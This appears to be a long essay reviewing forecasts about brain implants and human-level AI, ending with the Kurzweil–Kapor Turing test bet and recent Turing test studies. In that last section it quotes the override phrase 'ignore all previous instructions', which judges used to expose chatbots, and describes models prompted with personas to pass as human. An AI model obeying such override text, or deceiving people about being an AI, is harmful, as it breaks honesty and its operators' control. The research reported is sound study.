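Building a brain interface requires much less knowledge of neuroscience than emulating a brain. To let someone move a cursor by thought, engineers only have to find brain activity that changes reliably when the person tries to move, and they can ignore most of what the rest of the brain is doing. By 2004 surgeons were already implanting such devices in people, so some forecasters could base their forecasts on patients. Others had no trials to draw on and reasoned from what technology in general seemed likely to make possible.

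The two groups mostly had different users in mind. A person who can't move or speak may accept brain surgery to control a slow, wobbly cursor. Healthy people already have hands and voices, so an implant would have to be much better than those to be worth an operation.

### How an interface works

A fine electrode inside the cortex can pick up the spikes of neurons within roughly a tenth of a millimetre. Electrodes on the brain's surface, on the tough membrane around it or inside a blood vessel do less damage to brain tissue, but they register only the combined activity of many cells. A chip turns the voltages into numbers, such as how many spikes each electrode recorded in the last fraction of a second.

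A decoder then converts the numbers into a command. Hochberg, Serruya and colleagues (2006), in *Neuronal ensemble control of prosthetic devices by a human with tetraplegia*, used one of the simplest kinds in the first trial of BrainGate, an implant with 96 recording electrodes. If n_i(t − k) is the number of spikes from source i, k time-steps ago, a decoder of this kind puts the cursor's horizontal position at

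x(t) = a + Σ w_ik × n_i(t − k),

summed over all the sources and the most recent time-steps. A second formula of the same form gives the vertical position. The weights w have to come from examples, and a paralysed man cannot supply real hand movements. A technician therefore moved a cursor with a mouse while the participant imagined following it by hand, and the computer chose the weights that best predicted the technician's cursor from the participant's spikes.

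Speech decoders, which came much later, use neural networks. The network repeatedly estimates which sound the person is trying to make, and a language model turns these estimates into the most likely words, which can be shown as text or spoken by a synthetic voice. Movement decoders can control a robotic arm or electrically stimulate the person's own muscles.

Interfaces can also send signals into the brain. A short pulse of current makes nearby neurons fire, and the person may feel a touch, hear a sound or see a spot of light. The cochlear implant, which stimulates the hearing nerve in the inner ear, has been on sale since the 1980s, and surgeons had implanted about a million by 2022. Sending detailed information is difficult because each electrode excites many cells that wouldn't normally fire together.

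### What BrainGate's team reported and expected

The first BrainGate participant, called MN in the paper, was a 25-year-old man whose spinal cord had been severed by a knife in 2001. Surgeons implanted the electrodes in June 2004. Over nine months and 57 sessions, the team detected an average of about 27 neurons or small neuron clusters a day. When a target appeared on one of the four sides of the screen, MN hit it with the cursor 73–95% of the time, compared with 6.5% in a control condition. He took 2.5 seconds on average, while healthy people using a mouse took about one second. He also opened simulated e-mail, operated a television, and opened and closed a prosthetic hand.

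The most important finding was that his motor cortex still responded to imagined movement three years after the injury. The approach depended on this, and nobody could be sure of it beforehand.

The hardware did less well. The number of detectable signals fell after about six and a half months, and tests later found a fault in 54 electrodes that looked like a short circuit in the array, cable or connector. Hochberg and colleagues thought the evidence in MN's case didn't fit a biological cause, such as the scar tissue that people often blame when brain electrodes fail. A second participant abruptly lost most of his signals in month 11.

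Newspapers were less restrained than the researchers. VA Research Currents' *Brain-computer interfaces* (2007) recalls one headline announcing that a paralysed man "Moves Mountains with Mind". That week, *Mind Over Matter With the "Brain Gate"* (Johns, 2006) reported that John Donoghue, the senior author, acknowledged room for improvement.

Donoghue and colleagues at Brown University had set up a company, Cyberkinetics, to sell the technology. UChicago Medicine's *Brain-computer link lets paralyzed patients convert thoughts into actions* dates the company's incorporation to 2001. Cyberkinetics first aimed to help paralyzed people use e-mail, make telephone calls, and control lights and thermostats, and later to operate powered wheelchairs. In the longer term, the company hoped to connect the implant to stimulators that would move a person's own limbs or help control breathing and the bladder.

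Cyberkinetics was more careful with dates than with goals. It expected a limited launch of NeuroPort, a related system for hospital monitoring, early in 2006, according to BioWorld. A fully implantable, wireless BrainGate was to come "further out". An undated goal can't fail, so the company gets little credit for accuracy here, but it did get the order of events roughly right:

- By October 2006 a woman with a brainstem stroke had operated a motorised wheelchair by remote control, Rehab Management's *braingate system enables thought driven communication device and wheelchair control* (2006) reports.
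- In 2012 Hochberg's team described two people who used a robotic arm to reach and grasp. One of them drank coffee from a bottle, with an implant more than five years old.
- In 2017 another BrainGate participant fed himself with his own paralysed arm, which a computer moved by stimulating the muscles.

Each of these demonstrations involved one or two people, and Cyberkinetics went out of business without selling any of the technology. Tufts University's *Project History and Clinical Research* records that universities and hospitals took over the research with a new trial in 2008, and that another company acquired the BrainGate patents.

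### Walking, seeing and remembering

In January 2008 Miguel Nicolelis, a neurobiologist at Duke University, and colleagues in Japan announced that a monkey's brain activity had controlled a walking robot. The trade magazine CIO reported their hope that the work would help paralysed people walk again, but gave no year. Nicolelis later publicly promised that a paralysed person in a brain-controlled robotic suit would take a ceremonial kick at the opening of the 2014 World Cup in Brazil.

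On 12 June 2014 Juliano Pinto, who was paralysed from the chest down, nudged a ball in such a suit, meeting the promised deadline. However, the signals came from electrodes on his scalp, and a machine that can balance by itself needs only a very simple command. In 2023 a Swiss-led team described a more impressive result. A man with a partial spinal injury could stand, walk and climb stairs with the help of implants above his motor cortex, which detected his intention to step, and another implant that stimulated his spinal cord. This came fifteen years after the monkey experiment and was much closer to what people had understood Nicolelis to be hoping for.

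The forecast for retinal implants had a firmer date. In February 2007 the eye surgeon Mark Humayun said the Argus II could be on sale in about two years if its trial went well. The device sends pictures from a camera in a pair of glasses to 60 electrodes on the retina. It won European approval in 2011 and American approval in 2013, about two and four years later than he had forecast. Users could make out light, shapes and sometimes large letters. Humayun's estimate was probably so close because he had already tested an earlier version in people.

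A newer implant, PRIMA, has restored useful reading to some people who had lost central vision to macular degeneration. It is a chip two millimetres wide with 378 light-sensitive pixels, which a surgeon slides under the retina. Glasses project an enlarged infrared image onto the chip, and each pixel converts the light into current. Holz and colleagues (2025) reported on 38 people in five countries in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the 32 tested after a year, 27 were using the implant at home to read letters, numbers or words. Nineteen participants had a total of 26 serious complications, most of which cleared up within two months.

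Memory implants have progressed more slowly. Theodore Berger's group at the University of Southern California was designing a chip to replace a damaged part of the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories. The chip would take the signals entering the damaged part, calculate what a healthy one would send out, and stimulate the next cells in that pattern. New Scientist reported in 2003 that the group would test the chip first on slices of rat brain, then in live rats within six months, and then in monkeys. The group published a successful test in live rats in 2011, around seven years later than forecast.

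The method reached people in 2018, when Berger and his collaborators tested it in eight epilepsy patients who already had temporary electrodes in the hippocampus. The patients remembered pictures about 35% better when the computer stimulated them with patterns calculated from their own brain activity. The result is striking for a few days in a hospital, but a prosthesis that someone could take home is still a long way off, and no company sells one.

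These forecasts were too optimistic by very different amounts. Humayun needed to finish a trial of a device that already worked in people, but Berger's six-month forecast was for an invention that had not yet worked in a living animal.

### Broadband minds and thinking at computers

The National Science Foundation report that Roco and Bainbridge edited in 2002 promised fast, broadband interfaces between brains and machines within 10 to 20 years. *Carried Away with Convergence*, a hostile review in The New Atlantis, lists brain-to-brain interaction, a "hive mind" and a PhD in mathematics with "one click" among the report's other ideas. It describes the report as a collection of "various and unrelated statements" from a symposium. That may explain why the report doesn't connect its general argument, that four sciences were converging, to its 10-to-20-year forecast.

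The interfaces were due by 2022, and the forecast failed in any sense that would have interested its readers. In 2002, US regulators classed internet connections as high-speed if they carried at least 200,000 bits per second. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reported in 2024 that its first participant controlled a cursor at about 8 bits per second, close to what people manage with a mouse. The forecast looks better if one counts raw signals, since BrainGate researchers reported in 2021 that they had transmitted 48 million bits per second wirelessly from 200 electrodes. But almost all of that data is electrical detail that the decoder discards, and the user only gets control of a cursor.

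Brain-to-brain interaction arrived in a very limited form. In 2013 a researcher at the University of Washington imagined firing a cannon in a video game, which triggered a magnetic pulse to the brain of a colleague across campus and made the colleague's finger press the button. The system transmitted one bit at a time.

Intel's forecasts were more specific. In November 2009, CIO reported that by 2020 people would open documents and surf the web with their brain waves, without needing a keyboard and mouse, using surgically implanted sensors developed by Intel. The year appears only in the reporter's summary. Intel scientist Dean Pomerleau was less definite, saying that "Eventually people may be willing to be more committed" to implants. Edwards (2009), in *Intel wants a chip implant in your brain*, turned this into a prediction for the next decade or so, and doubted that many healthy people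 would volunteer.

Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, said at the company's developer conference (IDF) that machines could directly understand human thought and that "IDF 2020 seems like a reasonable stop for that". Scott notes in *Mind reading computers by 2020* that Rattner also conceded there was no business plan yet.

Intel's evidence for an implant was thin. Pomerleau's team had used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, to show that different people's brains respond in similar ways to the same word. An MRI scanner needs an enormous magnet and can't be shrunk into a chip, so an implant would have to measure something else. By 2023, functional MRI research had advanced enough for a team at the University of Texas to use it with a language model to recover the gist of stories that people heard or silently imagined. But each volunteer first had to spend about 16 hours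 in the scanner, and a decoder trained on other people's brains worked very poorly.

The forecast about keyboards and mice failed outright. Rattner's forecast also failed, unless rough paraphrases obtained with a hospital scanner three years after his date count as "understanding".

The same articles included a forecast from Charles Higgins of the University of Arizona, who had built a robot steered by a moth's brain. In late 2007 he predicted that people would be using computers made partly of living tissue in 10 to 15 years, which meant by 2022 at the latest. In 2025 the Australian company Cortical Labs began selling a computer with living human neurons on a chip, mainly to laboratories. If use by a few researchers is enough to fulfill the forecast, it came true about three years late.

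Kurzweil's forecasts were more ambitious. His 1999 book predicted that by 2029 implants for memory and reasoning would become available and high-bandwidth connections to the brain would be perfected. In 2005 he expected nanorobots in the brain's capillaries to provide full-immersion virtual reality by the late 2020s. They would block signals from the real senses and replace them with artificial ones.

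Neither forecast is quite due, but the second will almost certainly fail. A brain capillary is less than a hundredth of a millimetre wide, and a machine small enough to pass through one would need power and a way to find its position and communicate through the skull. Millions of these machines would have to work at once without blocking the blood supply. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil moved his forecast for the nanorobots to the 2030s.

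In 2025 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the nearest thing to them so far. The team attached electronic devices about the size of a cell to immune cells and injected them into mice. The immune cells carried the devices through the bloodstream to an inflamed part of the brain, where the devices, powered by infrared light from outside, stimulated nearby neurons. The devices don't record anything, and inflammation determines where they go. Still, the experiment makes the general idea look less absurd than it did in 2005.

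### From a wobbly cursor to conversation

Brain interfaces for communication improved slowly for about fifteen years and then quickly. Pandarinath and colleagues (2017) had participants pick letters with a cursor. Willett and colleagues (2021) decoded imagined handwriting instead, because each letter produces a more distinctive pattern of activity than a straight movement does. In 2023 Willett's team at Stanford and Metzger's in San Francisco decoded attempted speech from women who could no longer speak intelligibly. Card and colleagues (2024) then did the same for Casey Harrell, a man with the paralysing disease ALS. Metzger's team laid electrodes on the surface of the cortex, while the others inserted them into it.

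| Study | Method | Electrodes used | Words per minute | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandarinath (2017), best participant | Cursor on a keyboard | 192 | 8 | Speed counts correct letters only |
| Willett (2021) | Imagined handwriting | 192 | 18 | 6% of letters |
| Willett (2023) | Attempted speech, 125,000-word vocabulary | 128 | 62 | 24% of words |
| Metzger (2023) | Attempted speech, 1,024-word vocabulary | 253 | 78 | 25% of words |
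| Card (2024) | Attempted speech, 125,000-word vocabulary | 256 | 32 | 2.5% of words |
| Card (2025), same man at home | Attempted speech, 125,000-word vocabulary | 256 | 56 | Under 1% of words in tests |

Ordinary conversation runs at around 150 words a minute. The fall in errors after 2023 probably matters more than the speed, because conversation is exhausting when every fourth word is wrong.

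The last row also addresses an old worry about durability. Over nearly two years, Harrell used the system for more than 3,800 hours, mostly without researchers present, and kept a full-time job. Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026) reports that he can now talk for twelve hours at a stretch. He is one person, and others may do worse. The second participant in MN's trial, for instance, never controlled a cursor as well as MN did.

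Neuralink is also testing its implant for speech. In its VOICE trial, the implant turned a patient's imagined speech into audible words in a copy of the patient's earlier voice, according to Myle in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*. Detailed results have not yet appeared in a journal.

### Who had an implant in late 2026

| Group | Position of electrodes | People | Status |
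|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink (US) | Inside the cortex | More than 30 | US approval for a pivotal trial, November 2026 |
| Synchron (US) | In a vein beside the motor cortex | 10 with the first version | Paused enrolment for its second version, November 2026 |
| Neuracle (China) | On the membrane around the brain | 32 in trials, then paying patients | On sale in China |
| Paradromics (US) | Inside the cortex | First trial participants in 2026 | Recruiting across the US |
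| NeuroXess (China) | Under the membrane, on the brain | In trials | Fast-track review in China |

The first commercial product came from China, where regulators approved Neuracle's implant, NEO, on 13 March 2026. A surgeon in Shanghai implanted the first one outside a trial on 13 July. China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) describes a coin-sized device that detects when a paralysed person tries to move a hand and drives a robotic glove. It has only eight electrodes, while MN's implant had 96 in 2004. The makers accepted a less detailed signal in exchange for safer surgery and a device that does one useful job.

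One approval does not establish a mass market. *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (Liu, 2026) reports that 43 Chinese companies had raised 9.37 billion yuan by May, but most were still in research, trials or early medical use. NeuroXess entered the fast-track scheme in July, according to *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (Qi, 2026).

In the United States, Neuralink announced on 25 November that it could begin a pivotal trial, which is designed to support an application for approval. The implant remains experimental, and the company didn't say how many people would take part or when the trial would end, according to *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026). In June, the trade press article *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (Alexander, 2026) had already described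 the leading companies as moving from feasibility studies to pivotal trials, though they still had to prove long-term safety and everyday usefulness.

Paradromics began its human trial of a speech implant in 2026. In October it announced that participants no longer had to live within a four-hour drive of a trial site (Paradromics, 2026).

Synchron shows that even a short-term forecast can easily slip. Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) reported that in June the company planned to start its own pivotal trial before the end of the year. On 12 November it stopped enrolling patients in the trial of its second version because of a problem with the lead, the wire that connects the electrodes in the vein to the electronics. Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) adds that the company had found no safety hazard and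 that regulators had not ordered the pause. The first version has done better, with one person using it for over five years.

Patrick-Krueger and colleagues counted 67 people in trials of implanted brain interfaces up to the end of 2023. Neuralink's and Neuracle's patients bring the total to around 130, not including those of the newer companies. The count excludes people with cochlear implants and other stimulators.

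Almost none of these people were healthy. The known exceptions are researchers who experimented on themselves. Kevin Warwick, a British engineer, had electrodes put into a nerve in his arm in 2002. Phil Kennedy, an American neurologist, paid a surgeon in Belize to implant electrodes in his brain in 2014. He temporarily lost the ability to speak after the operation and had most of the hardware taken out within months. No company was selling a brain implant to healthy people in December 2026.

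### Counting neurons

Forecasters could have checked the visions against one published trend. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording, in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (2011), collected 56 studies from five decades and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. The largest recordings around 2010 had a couple of hundred neurons, so at that rate they would reach roughly a thousand by 2026.

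This forecast was too cautious for electrodes in animals. By 2019 a laboratory had recorded nearly 3,000 neurons in one mouse with eight Neuropixels probes, thin needles that each carry hundreds of recording sites. Microscopes have recorded about a million neurons, a number the old trend would not have reached until the end of the century. But they have not advanced human implants, because they detect neurons that glow when active, which requires genetic modification and a window in the skull.

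Counting only electrodes implanted in people gives a rate close to the original trend. BrainGate had 96 electrodes in 2004, and Neuralink's implant had 1,024 when Noland Arbaugh became the first person to receive it in January 2024, a doubling every 5.7 years. Within weeks, about 85% of the threads carrying Arbaugh's electrodes had slipped out of place, leaving perhaps 150 working electrodes. Neuralink changed its software to restore his control and placed the threads deeper in later patients.

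If the number of electrodes in an implant kept doubling every 5.7 years, it would reach one for every neuron in a human brain in the 2170s. That date is a fair measure of how far Kurzweil's nanorobots were from the trend, though he would reply that they are a different technology and don't have to follow it.

The trend is a much worse guide to what an implant can do for a patient. Harrell has fewer than three times as many electrodes as MN had, and tripling MN's electrodes would not have let MN hold a conversation. Most of the improvement came from better decoders and from recording where the brain controls speech. A forecaster who extrapolated neuron counts in 2010 would have rightly dismissed a broadband link to the whole brain, but might also have wrongly dismissed conversation through an implant by 2025.

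### Why demonstrations took so long to become products

NEO was approved 22 years after MN's operation, which is slow but not unusual. American regulators approved the first cochlear implant in 1984, 23 years after surgeons first tried one in Los Angeles, and the Argus retinal implants took nine years to get from the first patient to European approval. Someone who knew these cases in 2009 should have been sceptical that healthy people would be able to buy implants by 2020, because no company had begun testing one for them.

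Surgery accounts for some of the delay. Any brain operation carries a small risk of bleeding or infection, and once electrodes are in place, supporting cells wall them off and push neurons out of range. The safety record so far is fairly reassuring. Rubin and colleagues (2023) reviewed 14 BrainGate participants over a combined 12,203 days and found 68 device-related problems, six of them serious. None led to death, infection inside the skull or removal of the implant.

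But fourteen people are too few to reliably reveal a complication that affects one person in a hundred. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, finds that studies of all the main designs are small, have incomplete follow-up, and sometimes count the same people twice. He concludes that none of the designs can yet be considered generally safe. Larger and longer trials would settle the question, but they take years and a lot of money.

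Regulators also weigh risk against benefit. A few per cent chance of serious harm may be acceptable for someone too paralysed to move or speak, but it almost certainly isn't for someone who wants to answer e-mail faster. A company would have to show a large benefit to get permission for a trial with that aim.

An implant's manufacturer may fail while patients still depend on the device, a risk that demonstrations don't measure. Second Sight, which made the Argus II, stopped producing it in 2019 and nearly closed in 2020. More than 350 people had received an Argus implant, and in 2022 IEEE Spectrum found some of them with failing devices that nobody would repair. Pixium Vision, the French company that developed PRIMA, became insolvent during its trial, and the American company Science Corporation bought the technology.

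Meanwhile, the alternatives to implants improved. Touchscreens, which need no surgery, spread to billions of people, although Pomerleau had expected people to tire of taking a device out of their pocket and working it with their fingers. In one study, 168,000 volunteers typed on ordinary keyboards at 52 words a minute, about Harrell's speed. Speech recognition on a phone is roughly three times as fast. In 2009 these alternatives were already on sale or in development inside the same industry, and forecasting that implants would replace the keyboard meant assuming that they would stop improving.

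### Were the visions only late?

There is a reasonable case that they were. In 2026, some people open documents and surf the web by thought through an implant, as the Intel articles described. One man uses his implant to do his job. A government has approved a device for sale, and investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into companies that barely existed in 2015. If decoders keep improving and surgery keeps getting safer, the remaining difference between patients and healthy buyers could shrink. DJ Seo, a co-founder of Neuralink, said in 2025 that he expected an otherwise healthy person to get its implant in three or four years.

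Some users share the larger ambition. According to Vance's *The Merge*, Arbaugh wanted to play video games again and help other patients, but he also loved the idea of becoming a cyborg. Vance presents him as a first step towards joining human and artificial intelligence. For now, the implant lets him operate a computer, which he could previously do only with a stick in his mouth.

In 2025 Meta began selling an interface that needs no surgery. It is a wristband that detects the electrical signals by which nerves make muscles contract, so that tiny finger movements control a pair of smart glasses. Meta's researchers reported handwriting input at about 21 words a minute. A generous reader could count this as Intel's forecast coming true, since healthy people buy the band to control a machine with signals from their nervous system, but it came five years late and reads those signals at the wrist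 instead of the brain.

That judgment is too generous, because the Intel and science-foundation forecasts were about more than whether such devices could exist. Researchers had shown in 2006 that a person could control a cursor with an implant. The forecasts were also that by about 2020 ordinary people would want an implant, and that it would carry far more information than fingers or speech. Both claims are still false in late 2026, and the wristband succeeds because it doesn't require an implant.

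Paralysed patients got a fast and reliable way to communicate about two years after the 2002 report's deadline, but they never got the broadband link it forecast. Keyboards will probably still be on sale in 2029, when, if Seo is right, one healthy volunteer will get an implant, nine years after Intel's date.

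## Individual forecasts of human-level AI

Unlike brain emulation and brain interfaces, human-level AI doesn't require work with living or preserved tissue, which has been slow and expensive. But between 1999 and 2010, most people who predicted when it would arrive still based their dates on the brain. They estimated when computers would be as fast as a brain, or when scientists would understand the brain well enough for programmers to copy its methods.

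| Forecaster | Due | Forecast | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | 2029 | A computer passes the Turing test | Not yet due |
| Mitchell Kapor | 2029 | No computer passes it by then | Not yet due |
| Shane Legg | 2028, as an even chance | Roughly human-level AI | Not yet due |
| Vernor Vinge | 2030 at the latest | Intelligence greater than human | Not yet due |
| Hans Moravec | About 2040 | Robots that reason as well as people | Not yet due |
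| Justin Rattner | 2050 | The gap between people and machines closes | Not yet due |
| Ben Goertzel | 2016 | Superhuman AI, if people try hard enough | Failed |

Most of these verdicts could change within four years, and they depend unusually heavily on what each person meant.

### Dates, definitions and reasons

Kurzweil defined human-level AI as the ability to pass the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the test, a judge exchanges text messages with a computer and a person without knowing which is which, and the computer passes if judges can't reliably tell them apart. Kurzweil expected the hardware and the reverse-engineered brain to be ready by the end of the 2020s, and AI Impacts quotes his claim that passing would then indicate "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". His forecast therefore has two parts, that a computer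 would pass the test and that it would be as intelligent as a person, and the first could come true without the second.

In 2011 Legg told an interviewer that he gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe. At the end of that year he left his earlier forecast unchanged, as a log-normal distribution (a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates) with its peak in 2025 and its mean in 2028. He had allowed for much more delay in the interview, since a log-normal curve that starts in 2011 with that peak and mean reaches 90% in about 2036.

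He also expected an intermediate step, an "impressive proto-AGI", by the end of 2019. This would be a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve simple problems that were new to it. DeepMind's Gato came closest in May 2022. This neural network played video games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm, but it did not process sound and was weak on new problems. Even if Gato counts, this step came about two and a half years late.

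In his 1999 book, Moravec expected four generations of robots about a decade apart, with abilities comparable to a lizard's in 2010, a mouse's in 2020, a monkey's in 2030 and a person's in 2040. He expected companies to pay for each generation because it could do more kinds of work than the last. His 1988 book gave 2010 as the date for a $10 million supercomputer as fast as a brain, which was a forecast about hardware. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* also lists a 1988 forecast by him for 2010, but its source appears to be a 2021 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which presents Moravec's view in an imagined conversation.

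Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In a 2007 talk he still considered it the most likely outcome for the near future, barring a catastrophe. His forecast required more than Kurzweil's, since a machine that only equalled people wouldn't count. But it could be met in several ways, including by AI programs, computer networks that become intelligent as a whole, and people whose intelligence computers or biology had improved. That makes it easier to fulfil than a forecast that depends on reverse-engineering the brain.

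In 2006 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave a talk called *Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)*. His company was building a program from separate parts for logic, learning and memory, which he had designed to work together like the faculties of a mind. By 2016 no such program had reached human level. The condition "if we really, really try" is so loose that almost any failure could be blamed on a lack of effort, though Goertzel could fairly reply that nobody had funded the attempt on the scale he wanted.

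Rattner's forecast is the vaguest. Intel (2008) announced that its chief technology officer "Says Gap between Humans, Machines Will Close by 2050". In the speech, Rattner said only that "there is speculation" that machines could overtake people in their ability to reason "in the not so distant future". He supported this with the general pace of progress and some demonstrations, including a robot hand that could sense objects just before touching them. A month earlier he had told Computerworld that the line between human and machine intelligence might begin to blur as early as 2012. The 2012 date can't be scored because people could argue either way about whether the line has begun to blur.

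### Why sceptics expected failure

Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil in 2002 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1* (2002), the Long Now Foundation's page on the bet, gives the stake as $20,000. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

Kapor's *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), an essay on Kurzweil's website KurzweilAI, begins with how much ground the Turing test covers. A judge may ask about anything in human experience, from art to personal relationships, and may ask the candidate to connect one topic with another. He argues that people can talk about such things because they have bodies, senses and feelings. Most of what they know this way is tacit, meaning that they have never put it into words and perhaps couldn't. Kurzweil expected a machine to learn much of what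 it needed from scanned books. Kapor replies that tacit knowledge isn't in books, so a smart judge would expose the machine by asking about the most human parts of life.

He also doubted that engineers could get around this by copying the brain. Scientists knew very little about how the brain works together with the hormones that regulate emotion, and nobody had shown that information processing accounts for everything a conscious person does. He thought the comparison of brains with computers would be abandoned, as the older comparison with telephone switchboards had been.

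Kapor could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because he thought both depended on recalling facts. IBM's Watson won *Jeopardy!* nine years later.

Kurzweil (2002), *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, calls Kapor's essay a "thorough and concise statement of the classic arguments". The essay was more specific than most scepticism of the time. When IEEE Spectrum asked prominent technologists in 2008 when machines would surpass people, Gordon Moore, whose observation about chips had inspired much of the optimism, answered "never". He thought machines might outdo people intellectually but would not match everything a human body can do. The psychologist Steven Pinker said that being able to imagine such a future was no evidence that it was likely. Paul Allen's 2011 "complexity brake"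 argument was about the brain, so it has little bearing on AI that people develop without understanding the brain.

### The rules of the bet

Turing left many details of his test open, so Kurzweil and Kapor wrote their own rules, which KurzweilAI published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). A committee with one member for each side and one neutral member chooses three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. In each trial, every judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text message for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. A full session has at least three trials.

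Each judge then says whether each candidate is human or machine, and ranks the four from least to most human. The computer must meet two conditions:

- It convinces at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- Its median rank is at least as high as the median rank of two or more of the foils.

All the candidates are allowed to invent life stories. This weakens Kapor's argument a little, because the machine doesn't need experiences of its own if it can describe someone else's convincingly.

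Even a computer that judges couldn't tell from a person could easily fail a trial because of the ranking condition. It would do only as well as a typical foil, so it would finish in the top two of four about half the time, or somewhat more often because ties count in its favour. On the other hand, Kurzweil may call for extra sessions before 2029 if he raises the money, and a single pass wins him the bet. The published rules don't say how many of a session's three or more trials the computer has to pass, so the committee would have to settle that first.

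### Turing tests in 2025 and 2026

The best evidence on short conversations comes from Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), whose results first appeared in 2025. They recruited 126 students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. A judge chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. If judges chose the AI 50% of the time, they did no better than chance.

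Jones and Bergen gave some models a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, along with background information such as recent news. Others also received a persona, a shy young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. To check that the judges were paying attention, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. They then ran 396 games of 15 minutes each to answer the objection that five minutes is too short.

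Segersven and Henttonen (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026) ran a Turing test in Finnish. They expected the AI to do worse than in English because models have seen much less Finnish. Each judge put written questions to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2, and games took 30 to 100 minutes. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (*The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, 2025) tried to make the test harder by paying both the judge and the person being questioned a bonus if the judge identified the AI.

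| Test | Length | AI system | AI chosen as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen | 5 minutes | Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% |
| Jones and Bergen | 5 minutes | Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% |
| Jones and Bergen | 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| Jones and Bergen | 5 minutes | ELIZA | 23% |
| Jones and Bergen | 15 minutes | GPT-5 with persona | 59% |
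| Jones and Bergen | 15 minutes | Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | 30–100 minutes | ChatGPT 5.2 with persona | 44%, and 8% undecided |
| Rahimov and colleagues | 5 minutes | Llama 3.2 1B with persona | 29% |
| Rahimov and colleagues | 5 minutes | Llama 3.2 1B without persona | 7% |

The low scores in the last two rows are probably due more to the model than to the stricter design, because the larger Llama has about 400 times as many parameters as Llama 3.2 1B. Rahimov and colleagues also describe a test without a time limit in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97% of the time. That result is a better reason not to rely on short chats, though GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023.

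The Finnish result comes from only 36 games, so the judges' true accuracy could plausibly have been anywhere from about 35% to 68%. Although the games were long, the conversations typically had only about five questions. The researchers also told the model how long the human's answer was so that it could match its length.

These experiments also tested Kapor's argument. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies in Jones and Bergen's games. Jones and Bergen suggest that models answer such questions well because people have written so much about experiences like being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Kapor seems to have underestimated how much tacit knowledge people put into writing. The judges who did best typed nonsense or commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", which do little to test knowledge of human experience.

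Some evidence supports Kapor, though. Finnish judges who looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories or tastes, did slightly better than chance. Segersven and Henttonen also cite a test with rock climbers, in which the AI got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

Informal language fooled the Finnish judges most. They mentioned it in 23 of their assessments, always as a sign of a human, and only two of the 23 were correct. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones's co-author Ben Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a system seems rather than how intelligent it is. He also thought the models could act human but might not be able to work out on their own what that requires. The Finnish test suggests newer models can, since ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own persona instructions from a brief description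 of the experiment.

Machines are still much easier to recognise by voice than by text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges listened to spoken conversations, and none of the 11 systems passed as human more than 38% of the time in English or Chinese. Real speakers were judged human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. These results don't affect the bet, which allows only text.

### Who is winning the bet

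Nobody had settled the bet by December 2026, and none of these experiments met its rules. The longest conversations in the American study lasted 15 minutes instead of two hours, each judge compared the AI with one person instead of three, and no committee had chosen the judges. The choice of judges matters because a committee could pick people who know the typical signs of a language model.

Kurzweil hasn't tried to win his bet on a technicality. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) points out that this was not the test in the bet. Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking, neither conceded nor claimed the bet, and expected a long period of dubious claims. In the *Ray Kurzweil* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said he didn't think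 15 minutes was long enough for the test, so by his own standard the American results don't make him the winner.

Kurzweil is still the favourite to win the bet. In September 2025, 524 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass under the bet's rules before 2030. Models have improved a lot since then, but a company might have to train one specially for the test, because most chatbots are trained to say that they are AI.

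### What AI could do by December 2026

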